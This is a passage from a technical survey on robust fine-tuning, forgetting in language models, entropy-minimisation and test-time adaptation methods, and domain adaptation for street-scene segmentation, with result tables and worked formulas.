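Plain fine-tuning still makes CLIP less robust in recent tests. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares several remedies on a smaller CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. FLYP fine-tunes with CLIP's original objective of matching images to captions, TPGM limits how far each layer may move from its pretrained weights, and SPD pulls selected layers back towards them. The "hard photographs" are two sets of unaltered images that classifiers tend to misclassify.

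| Method | ImageNet | Three shifted sets | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.4 | 62.6 | 52.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 60.4 | 39.4 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 66.6 | 50.0 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 64.7 | 50.9 |
| TPGM | 82.9 | 65.5 | 50.9 |
| SPD | 82.4 | 64.9 | 50.4 |

WiSE-FT, the oldest of the four remedies, did best on the shifted sets. On the hard photographs, all four recovered most of what fine-tuning had lost, but none quite matched the original model.

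*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses an idea similar to feature distortion. Its method, DiVE, is designed to preserve the arrangement of CLIP's features during fine-tuning by shifting every example's features by the same amount in the same direction.

Developers with very few labels can leave the foundation model frozen and train an adapter, a small network that adds a correction to its features. In *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, Roschkowski (2025) trained several adapters for CLIP and DINOv2, each with randomly chosen settings, on 2 to 16 images per class and averaged their corrections. The averaged adapter was more accurate and more robust to shifted ImageNet images than any single adapter. With averaging, developers also don't need to tune the settings, which they would rarely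 have enough validation images to do.

Robot models fine-tuned on a narrow set of scenes can be very fragile. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. After training on the standard LIBERO simulations, two strong models, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, had success rates that fell by 37.6 and 52.3 percentage points when the visual conditions changed. The success rate of the paper's own method, DILL, fell by 12.5 points. A control model did about as well as DILL on the original scenes (82.0% against 81.6%) but far worse on the changed ones (38.2% against 69.1%), so success on familiar scenes did not predict robustness here. The paper did not measure the models' robustness before fine-tuning, so how much of the fragility fine-tuning caused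 is unknown.

Resistance to deliberate attack is separate from robustness to distribution shift. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, the original CLIP model and all the fine-tuned models in the table above scored zero on ImageNet images altered to fool them. TeCoA, a method that trains against such attacks, scored 31.2 on the altered images, but its score on the ordinary shifted sets was 47.2, well below that of zero-shot CLIP.

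*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) offers little evidence about distribution shift, despite its title. John and Behmanush fine-tuned three convolutional networks on small images and then added adversarial or random noise. They tested no natural shift and did not compare the results with linear probing or a network trained from scratch, so they cannot tell what fine-tuning contributed. Their numbers also need checking, because DenseNet's scores under random noise and under an adversarial attack are identical to two decimal places on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which looks like a copying error.

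### Reinforcement learning and forgetting in language models

For language models, researchers have mostly asked whether fine-tuning on one task damages a model's other abilities, an effect called forgetting. The image experiments instead keep the task the same and change the inputs. In both cases, fine-tuning a model on some data also changes its behaviour on tasks or inputs outside that data.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on the current model's own outputs is called on-policy.

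Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They ran dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, old abilities hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more of the old abilities, especially when the new task was mathematics.

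They found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y)/π(y)],

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and the tuned model give to answer y. It is zero when the two agree and large when the tuned model has become unlikely to give answers that the original favoured. In a small image experiment, a curve based on this number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and measures of weight change for 34% to 58%. In the language models the figure was 71%.

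That small experiment also suggests why reinforcement learning moves a model less. The network had to classify digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Suppose that for some image of an even digit the original network gives 30% to "4", 10% to "8" and 60% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning can eliminate the odd digits and keep the ratio between "4" and "8", ending at 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". Supervised training in which the label is always "8" pushes the network to 100% for "8". Both networks are now always right, but the second has moved further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning of this kind reaches the always-correct solution closest to the original, although the proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀).

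If staying close to the original network's outputs matters more than the algorithm, supervised training on the right labels should limit forgetting as well as reinforcement learning does. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to those outputs, and supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result for a simple classifier, in which correct examples can still cause forgetting if they also teach a preference among equally correct answers.

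Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The difference mostly remained when they removed the penalty that keeps reinforcement learning near the original model, so they credit on-policy data, which the model generates itself during training. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports that supervised training on a series of tasks cut a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, from 47.5% to 30.6%. Training on all the tasks at once still lowered the score by 14.3 points, so learning them in sequence was not the main cause of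 the drop.

### How much depends on the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy data is what prevents forgetting. They argue that earlier comparisons used settings that make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. On a tool-use task, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on retention of the model's earlier abilities. They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had found that supervised fine-tuning caused the most forgetting. With other settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

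Their main comparison is with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that is not reinforcement learning. The model generates its own answers, and a copy that is also given the example answer supplies the target probabilities for each next word. Joshi and colleagues chose settings for both methods by adding the gain on the new task to the average change on nine kinds of earlier ability, such as coding and refusing harmful requests. The table gives percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

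| New task | Method | Gain on new task | Loss on earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Science | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Supervised | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | Supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods are close on science and tool use, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates. Choosing settings by the new task alone could hurt performance elsewhere. For supervised training on science, it added 2.2 points to the gain on the new task but 7.1 points to the loss elsewhere. Wortsman and colleagues had found the same problem with CLIP.

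A low learning rate only partly prevents forgetting. When Chen and colleagues used one, the model forgot less but scored lower on the new task, even after more epochs. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), three models trained at a low rate on mathematics problems still lost between 7 and 9 points of general performance. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) even reports more forgetting at a lower rate. One epoch of training on reasoning examples lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower one, although the model also learned less of the new task at the lower rate.

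*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) controls for how much a model has learned by training tiny English-pretrained models on Spanish at different learning rates until all reached the same Spanish loss. Lower learning rates preserved more English, with diminishing returns. Mixing in replay data, which stands in for the earlier training, allowed a high learning rate without the usual forgetting.

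Together these results make it unlikely that supervised fine-tuning always causes severe forgetting, but they do not remove the advantage of reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared each method at its best over dozens of settings, so poor tuning is a less convincing explanation of their result, unless they searched too narrow a range. Joshi and colleagues directly compared supervised training with reinforcement learning in only a few cases.

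A model can also lose abilities within the task it is being trained on by reinforcement learning. When it gets every attempt at a problem right, or every attempt wrong, it learns nothing from that problem under the usual algorithm, so the effective training data shift as the model improves. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated the effect of this shift by saving the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and using them for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled.

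Training a Qwen model on mathematics answers in their original order left its average success 7.9 points below the best level it had reached on each problem. Shuffling the answers cut this loss to 3.6 points and raised the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts from 51.9% to 59.4%. Live training can't shuffle the answers because the later ones don't exist yet, but it can replay earlier successes, which also reduced forgetting in actual reinforcement learning.

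Developers would benefit from a warning sign of forgetting that does not require testing every earlier ability. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the size of the weight changes nor the training loss separated the runs that forgot badly from the others. They did not report trying the KL divergence on the new task, which Shenfeld and colleagues had found far more informative than weight changes. They did find a small set of tests that worked, which they picked using the science task and which covered general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful prompts. On both of the other tasks, scores on these three kinds of test led to the same settings as scores on all nine.

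## Entropy minimisation and adversarial training in image segmentation

Fine-tuning needs labelled examples, or at least a checker that can score a model's answers. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the target domain has neither, so developers need another signal to train on. In *ADVENT*, Vu, Jain and colleagues (2018) used the model's own uncertainty as that signal. Their two methods train a street-scene segmentation model to be more confident about unlabelled photographs, in the hope that it will also be right more often. Other researchers later applied this idea to models already in use and to language models, where it often helped at first and then did harm.

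### Scoring a segmentation

A segmentation network gives every pixel a probability for each class and predicts the most probable one. The share of correct pixels would be a poor score, because road and buildings fill much of a street image and a network could do well without finding a single bicycle. Researchers instead compute the intersection over union (IoU) for each class:

IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + false alarms + missed pixels).

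Suppose 100 pixels show bicycles and the network labels 80 pixels "bicycle", 60 of them correctly. It has 20 false alarms and 40 misses, so its IoU is 60/120, or 50%. The standard score, mIoU, is the mean IoU over all classes. Each class counts equally, so in a test with 19 classes, a 19-point gain on trains adds one point to the mIoU even if trains cover almost none of the pixels.

Vu and colleagues used two synthetic sources, GTA5 and SYNTHIA. They kept the 19 of GTA5's 33 classes that also occur in Cityscapes. SYNTHIA is a collection of computer-generated street scenes, and they took 9,400 labelled images from it, which share 16 classes with Cityscapes. Its viewpoints vary more than those in GTA5 or Cityscapes. The target was Cityscapes, with 2,975 photographs used without labels for training and 500 others for scoring. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Structured prototype regularization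 for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* that labelling one street image by hand can take up to 3.3 hours in bad weather.

### Making predictions more certain

A network trained only on synthetic images tends to make confident predictions on new synthetic images and uncertain ones on photographs. Vu and colleagues saw this in maps of prediction entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes. Entropy is high only along the borders of objects in synthetic images, but all over the image in photographs.

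For a pixel with class probabilities p₁ to p_C, the normalised entropy is

E = −(1/ln C) · Σ p_c ln p_c.

Normalised entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when all classes are equally probable. With three classes, the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give an entropy of 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64, and dividing by ln 3 gives a normalised entropy of about 0.58. The probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) give a normalised entropy of about 0.99.

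The simpler of the two methods, MinEnt, adds this quantity to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_seg(source) + λ · Σ E(target pixels).

At each step, the network segments labelled synthetic images and unlabelled photographs. The first term of the loss measures its errors on the synthetic images, and the second measures its uncertainty about the photographs. Training reduces both, with λ, the weight on the second term, set to 0.001.

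The argument for minimising entropy comes from semi-supervised learning, in which only some examples have labels. If the classes form separate clusters, the boundary between two classes should run through the sparse region between them. When the boundary cuts through a cluster instead, many examples lie close to it and the network is uncertain about them, so reducing entropy tends to move the boundary out of the cluster. The argument fails if the clusters do not match the classes.

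Entropy minimisation is closely related to self-training, in which a model trains on its most confident pseudo-labels and updates them as it improves. The self-training loss for a pixel is −ln p, where p is the probability of the predicted class. Vu and colleagues describe the entropy loss as a softer version of this loss, because it weights every class by its probability instead of treating the predicted class as certain.

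Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation treat uncertain pixels differently. With two classes, let p be the probability of the more likely class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two class scores has size 1 − p for a pseudo-label and p(1 − p) ln[p/(1 − p)] for entropy. At p = 0.55 these are 0.45 and 0.05, and at p = 0.8 they are 0.20 and 0.22. A pseudo-label thus has its largest effect where it is least reliable, which is why self-training needs a confidence threshold. MinEnt can do without one because entropy minimisation has little effect on a pixel whose two classes are almost equally likely.

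Both losses are sums over pixels, so they ignore how the parts of a scene are arranged. A segmentation with the road above the sky would have the same entropy loss as one with the sky above the road if the network were equally confident about both.

### Matching maps of uncertainty

Vu and colleagues' second method, AdvEnt, relies on real and synthetic streets having similar layouts. It trains the network until a discriminator cannot distinguish the network's uncertainty about photographs from its uncertainty about synthetic images.

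The discriminator receives a map of weighted self-information, which has one number for each class at each pixel:

I_c = −p_c ln p_c.

For a pixel with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the map contains the values 0.18, 0.23 and 0.23. Their sum is the pixel's entropy before normalisation, but the map keeps a separate value for each class at each pixel, so it shows which classes the network's predictions are uncertain about and where. When a prediction is almost certain, all the values are close to zero, whichever class the network predicts. The discriminator must therefore learn most about layout from less certain pixels, such as those at the edges of objects.

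Let D(I) be the probability that the discriminator gives to a map having come from a source image. Its loss is

L_D = −ln D(I_source) − ln[1 − D(I_target)],

which is small when it identifies both maps correctly. The segmentation network has the loss

L = L_seg(source) − λ ln D(I_target),

which falls when the discriminator mistakes a target map for a source map. If D(I_target) rises from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, −ln D(I_target) falls from 1.61 to 0.69.

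The segmentation network and the discriminator update their weights in turn, each to reduce its own loss. To make the discriminator misclassify target maps, the segmentation network has to give them the same pattern as source maps, which have low entropy except along borders. DANN applies a discriminator to hidden features, while AdvEnt applies one to a function of the outputs, but both can align a source class with a different target class.

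### Results and what they can show

The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes after training with GTA5 labels. VGG-16 and ResNet-101 are standard image networks, and ResNet-101 is the stronger of the two. Adapt-SegMap is an earlier method that applies a discriminator directly to the predicted probabilities.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 28.1 | not reported |
| Class-balanced self-training | 30.9 | not reported |
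| Adapt-SegMap | 35.0 | 42.4 |
| MinEnt | 32.8 | 42.3 |
| AdvEnt | 36.1 | 43.8 |
| MinEnt and AdvEnt combined | not reported | 45.5 |
| Training on real Cityscapes labels | 61.8 | 65.1 |

AdvEnt beat MinEnt with both networks. With ResNet-101 the gap was 1.5 points, and the "sidewalk" class, whose IoU rose from 18.7 to 36.5, accounts for 0.9 of them. AdvEnt was also better on roads, walls and terrain, but worse on bicycles (23.3 against 33.6) and traffic lights. This fits the idea that AdvEnt learns layout, which matters more for large surfaces than for small objects.

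The score of 45.5 comes from combining the outputs of two separately trained networks. Ensembles often beat single networks even when all their members use the same method, and Vu and colleagues don't report a score for two combined AdvEnt networks. The extra 1.7 points are therefore weak evidence that the two methods complement each other.

Vu and colleagues give no source-only mIoU for either network, so their tables do not show how much adaptation added. A baseline from another paper would not help much, because the choice of network and training recipe can change it by more than the difference between MinEnt and AdvEnt. On the same pair of datasets, for example, Romijnders and colleagues' source-only model scored 34.8, and a smaller network in a later paper scored 28.8. All these scores are also old, and Englert and Dubbelman's 2025 network did better with GTA5 labels alone than ResNet-101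 did here with real labels.

The object-detection experiment, which adapted detectors from Cityscapes to Cityscapes with added fog, does include a baseline trained only on clear images. Detectors draw boxes around objects and are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when they find more objects with fewer false alarms. In fog, the baseline scored 14.7, MinEnt 16.9 and AdvEnt 26.2, with AdvEnt raising the score for buses from 15.1 to 37.1. Adaptation clearly helped here, although the foggy images show the same kind of streets from the same camera positions, which suits a method that relies on layout.

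A method paper like this can show that a technique works in at least one setting, and it can compare variants fairly when they share a network, data and training recipe. Vu and colleagues compared MinEnt and AdvEnt this way. They also retrained Adapt-SegMap with ResNet-101, and it scored 42.2 instead of the published 42.4. But, as in the papers behind the surveys, they chose the datasets and settings for testing their own method. A lead of 1.4 points over a rival, without repeated runs, is weak evidence of which method would do better elsewhere.

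Scores taken from earlier papers can also contain errors. On SYNTHIA, Vu and colleagues' table lists class-balanced self-training at 36.1 on a 13-class subset, just below AdvEnt's 36.6. But the scores for those 13 classes in the same row average 40.7, which would put the older method about 4 points ahead, as it also is on all 16 classes.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Entropy minimisation raises the probability of whichever class is already most likely. If the network gives a pixel of pavement a 60% chance of being road, the entropy loss by itself pushes that probability higher. Vu and colleagues noticed that many of the unadapted model's predictions on photographs were confident and completely wrong.

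The entropy loss also has a trivial solution, since a network that predicts "road" for every target pixel with complete confidence has zero entropy. Training on labelled source images discourages this, but only to the extent that the network treats photographs and synthetic images alike. When Vu and colleagues made λ too large, entropy dropped too fast and the predictions became strongly biased towards a few classes.

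Even with a suitable λ, some classes nearly disappeared when VGG-16 was trained on SYNTHIA. The table gives the mIoU over 16 classes and the IoU for three of them.

| Method | mIoU | Road | Traffic light | Traffic sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 23.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Class-balanced self-training | 35.4 | 69.6 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| MinEnt | 27.5 | 37.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinEnt with class prior | 30.4 | 45.9 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
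| AdvEnt with class prior | 31.4 | 67.9 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

Vu and colleagues attribute very bad initial predictions for some classes to SYNTHIA's different viewpoints. Entropy minimisation and plain self-training both then reinforce those predictions. Class-balanced self-training, which selects pseudo-labels so that easy classes do not dominate, performed best by a clear margin.

The class prior is Vu and colleagues' own remedy. It adds the penalty

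L_prior = Σ max(0, μ·s_c − p̄_c),

where s_c is the share of source pixels that belong to class c, p̄_c is the average probability the network gives that class in a target image, and μ is 0.5. If poles make up 2% of the source pixels, the penalty starts when the average probability of "pole" in a photograph falls below 1%.

Adding the penalty improved MinEnt by 2.9 points but left traffic lights almost undetected. The penalty sets a minimum for each class without indicating which pixels belong to it, so a network can satisfy it by raising the probability of "pole" in the wrong places. It also applies to photographs that contain no poles. It takes the class frequencies from the source, and these can differ a good deal from those in the target.

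One result fits poorly with the idea that training should rely on confident predictions. With GTA5 and ResNet-101, MinEnt improved from 42.3 to 43.1 when Vu and colleagues applied the entropy loss only to the most uncertain 30% of pixels in each photograph. They suggest that the network already ranked the correct class narrowly first for many of these pixels. They say this is not true of VGG-16, so the approach depends on a network that is already fairly good. Without target labels, it is hard to know in advance whether a network is good enough. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes the opposite finding from a later method, EATA, that high-entropy images could hurt adaptation.

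Newer segmentation methods often use entropy as a filter. Fan and colleagues, for example, use it to discard unreliable target pixels, then compute an average feature vector for each class and pull the remaining pixels' features towards their class average.

### Adapting while the model is in use

ADVENT trains on source and target images together before deployment. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a model at test time without source data, using entropy as the only loss.

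Without source labels to hold the model in place, changing every weight is risky, and Wang and colleagues found that doing so never improved on the original model. Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the features between other layers. Such a layer first computes

x̄ = (x − m)/s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a feature, and then outputs γx̄ + β. Tent recalculates m and s from each test batch and adjusts γ and β to reduce the entropy of the predictions. These two sets of numbers make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. All the images in a batch share them, which makes it harder for the model to become confident about each image separately by simply boosting its top class.

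Much of Tent's benefit comes from recalculating the means and standard deviations, which involves no entropy loss. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this step cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and minimising entropy cut it further to 14.3%. A model trained with a domain discriminator on both source and target images had an error of 18.3%. For the shift from GTA5 to Cityscapes, a small segmentation network scored 28.8 without adaptation, 31.4 with the new statistics and 35.8 with Tent, so the entropy loss contributed more than half of the gain in that case.

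Wang and colleagues also report failures. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The unadapted model was wrong most of the time, so its confidence was a poor basis for adaptation. Tent also brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, which are replicas of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Their shifts are natural, with no obvious corruption to undo.

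### Collapse on long streams

Tent's original tests showed little sign of trouble over longer periods. When a model trained on house numbers was adapted to handwritten digits, its error kept falling, from 10.0% after one pass through the target data to 6.5% after 100. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer test in which the kind of corruption keeps changing. Each stream has 7.5 million images, and each image has two corruptions, such as blur and noise. Over successive images, one slowly gets stronger while the other fades. The difficulty is kept constant within each stream, so that a fall in accuracy would reflect damage to the model and not harder images.

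The table gives average accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 at three levels of difficulty. EATA minimises entropy on selected images and penalises changes to the original weights, while ETA is the same method without the penalty. RDumb uses ETA's loss but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
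| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Updating the statistics alone never caused a collapse, so the weight updates were the cause. The penalty accounted for the gap between EATA and ETA on the medium and hard streams, although ETA had looked stable on an earlier test one-tenth as long. With a vision transformer, however, EATA did worse than no adaptation (38.5% against 42.0% on the medium streams). Simply resetting the model periodically beat every published method Press and colleagues tried with the ResNet-50.

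*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports that Tent did not collapse on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and had the largest average benefit of the three methods compared. Its stream had 256 batches, while those in *RDumb* had about 117,000, so the two results are compatible. On longer streams, *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds that most recent methods still fail or collapse on the hard level. It also finds that resetting at fixed intervals can make a good method worse on the easier levels, presumably because this discards useful adaptation, and that better-timed resets help.

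Another common safeguard is a teacher, a slowly updated average of the model's past weights that supplies the training targets. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that such a teacher only delays collapse. With one method of this kind, accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images was 27.3% over the usual test sequence but 7.9% when they repeated the sequence 20 times. The unadapted model scored 18.0%. With the teacher frozen at its original weights, the figures were 28.8% and 31.3%. Even a slowly updated teacher absorbs some of the model's errors and passes them into the next round of targets, which freezing prevents.

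### Why it helps first and harms later

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested the usual explanation for the early gains, which is that confident predictions tend to be right, so reinforcing them strengthens correct answers. They removed every image that the model had initially classified correctly, about 45% of a set of noisy ImageNet images, then ran Tent on the rest and measured accuracy on separate images. Accuracy rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they kept all the images. It still rose by 7.9 points when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses.

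Reinforcing correct answers therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Press and colleagues found two phases in how the features change. At first, the features of the test images gather into tighter clusters that stay close to those of the training images, and accuracy rises. With further training, the clusters keep tightening but drift away from the training features. The model's final layer was trained on those features, so it increasingly assigns the drifting clusters to the wrong classes. In this second phase, larger drift was associated with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79 across datasets).

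According to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical imaging, a distribution shift can also merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins, and entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong grouping.

Measuring drift requires the training data, which test-time methods usually lack. Press and colleagues suggest counting how many predictions change during adaptation. The better clustered the original features were, the fewer predictions should flip. They gave more weight to flips of initially confident predictions and estimated a model's accuracy on 23 unlabelled datasets with an average error of 5.75 percentage points. Converting flips into accuracy requires some labelled data with other kinds of shift, and the conversion may not hold for a new kind.

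### The same loss in language models

A language model's next-word predictions are also probabilities, so researchers can minimise their entropy, using questions without answers as the unlabelled data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists ADVENT among the forerunners of this approach. One of the paper's methods uses reinforcement learning to reward a model only for being confident about each word it writes.

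This entropy reward raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on five mathematics tests from 24.9% to 42.9%. Two standard reinforcement learning methods that checked answers against the correct ones reached 42.1% and 43.9%. With Llama, a model family weaker at mathematics, the same reward raised the score on one test only from 40.6% to 41.0%, while training on correct answers raised it to 52.0%. Entropy minimisation lowered Llama's score on another test. It also barely helped on a task of predicting an individual's values, where Qwen's score rose from 65.9% to at most 66.3%.

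Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method works when the model is already capable and its confidence tracks correctness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, states the same two conditions. Similar conditions separated ADVENT's good results on GTA5 from its poor ones on SYNTHIA. The timing of when to stop the reinforcement learning turned out to be critical, and Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide it.

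In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *No Free Lunch* (2025), three confidence-based rewards improved most Qwen models for about 20 training steps, after which performance declined, sometimes to below the starting level. The models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders a reasoning step. Most of the early gain came from better instruction following rather than better reasoning, and models that already followed instructions well improved little. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains across several model families, even in models that already followed instructions well. But some of its largest gains were also in models that initially scored near zero because they had trouble following instructions.

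He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the rise and fall with a calculation for a related reward. The model answers a question many times, and every answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward of 1. If a share p of its answers currently agree, the best response to this reward has the share

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. Suppose that β is 1 and that 60% of the answers are the same wrong number. The share becomes 80% after one full round, 92% after two and 97% after three. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues proved that it ends with the initial majority answer as long as the majority does not change. They argue that other confidence rewards sharpen a model's initial preferences in much the same way.

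Their experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model mostly agree. When they trained it on single problems with an entropy reward, its most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only 3 of 25. Larger runs matched training on correct answers at first, then got worse while the reward kept rising. Under the entropy rewards, the model learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Careful tuning of the majority-vote reward delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps but did not prevent it.

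He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was usually wrong. In each case, it learned to solve two other problems that it had initially got wrong. As in the experiment with the removed images, training on mistakes changed shared weights in a way that helped on other examples.

Gains on a benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything new. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* reports that training a small Qwen mathematics model to be less certain, with no reward for correct answers, also raised its test scores by a large amount. If opposite objectives both help, part of the gain probably comes from something they share, such as better-formatted answers. Models may also have seen the test questions in pretraining. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*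 addresses this with a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data without the test questions. A single unlabelled example and about ten training steps still improved its reasoning substantially. The paper attributes the improvement to a change in how the model spreads its probability over words, since one example could teach it very little mathematics.

The proposed remedies also resemble those for images. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses a simplified model that trains on its own judgements. In runs that collapse, its self-assigned reward rises to 0.999 while its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. A bonus for keeping the model's average prediction across problems spread out can prevent this, much as ADVENT's class prior helps keep a network from ceasing to predict a class. He et al. found that training on small sets of problems avoids collapse, which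 makes the method safer for adapting a model to a narrow task. For longer training, they recommend rewards that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as those based on whether a program passes its tests.

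## Adaptation compared with stronger pretraining in image segmentation

ADVENT scored 45.5 on Cityscapes using labels from GTA5. Fan and colleagues list 37.1 for source-only training with an older network, so adaptation added about 8 points at the time. By 2025, a network initialized with DINOv2's weights scored 71.8 after source-only training on the same game images. Adaptation methods have also improved, and several research groups have published scores showing how much adaptation adds to stronger pretraining, and how much stronger pretraining adds to adaptation.

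### What replaced adversarial alignment

Few recent segmentation methods use a domain discriminator. Ou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OMUDA*, describe adversarial training as often unstable and sensitive to the design of the discriminator, and say that self-training has become the dominant approach. It uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. A training step runs roughly as follows:

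1. The student segments a labelled game image and learns from the true labels.
2. The teacher segments an unlabelled photograph, and its most probable class at each pixel becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The student segments an altered version of the photograph, often with objects from the game image pasted in, and learns from the pseudo-labels and the true labels of the pasted objects.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

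The last step is

θ_teacher ← α · θ_teacher + (1 − α) · θ_student.

With α = 0.999, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each step. This makes it a running average of the student's weights over roughly the last thousand steps, so its labels change more smoothly than the student's predictions. Sójka and colleagues found that such a teacher only delays collapse in test-time adaptation. Here the student also learns from true labels at every step, which should limit how far the two networks can drift.

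DAFormer, HRDA and MIC, three methods from 2022 and 2023, established most of the other parts. Confidence weighting reduces the influence of photographs on which the teacher is less confident. If the teacher's top class has a probability above 96.8% at 60% of the pixels, the loss for that photograph is multiplied by 0.6. A feature-distance loss penalises the student when its features move away from those of the original pretrained network, which guards against the kind of distortion that Kumar and colleagues studied. HRDA combines predictions for a whole scene with predictions for detailed crops. MIC adds masked-image consistency, which hides many patches of a photograph and trains the student to reproduce the labels that the teacher gave to the complete photograph. The student can only label the hidden patches by using their surroundings.

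On GTA5 to Cityscapes, DAFormer scored 68.3, HRDA 73.8 and MIC 75.9. Much of the improvement since ADVENT comes from the change of network. In *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026) ran the three training methods on both ResNet-101, which ADVENT used, and MiT-B5, a newer transformer, with both networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training method | ResNet-101 | MiT-B5 |
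|---|---|---|
| DAFormer | 57.6 | 66.7 |
| HRDA | 62.7 | 73.7 |
| MIC | 63.5 | 75.2 |

Changing the network added 9 to 12 points, and going from DAFormer's training method to MIC's added 6 to 8.5.

### Better pretraining under the same adaptation

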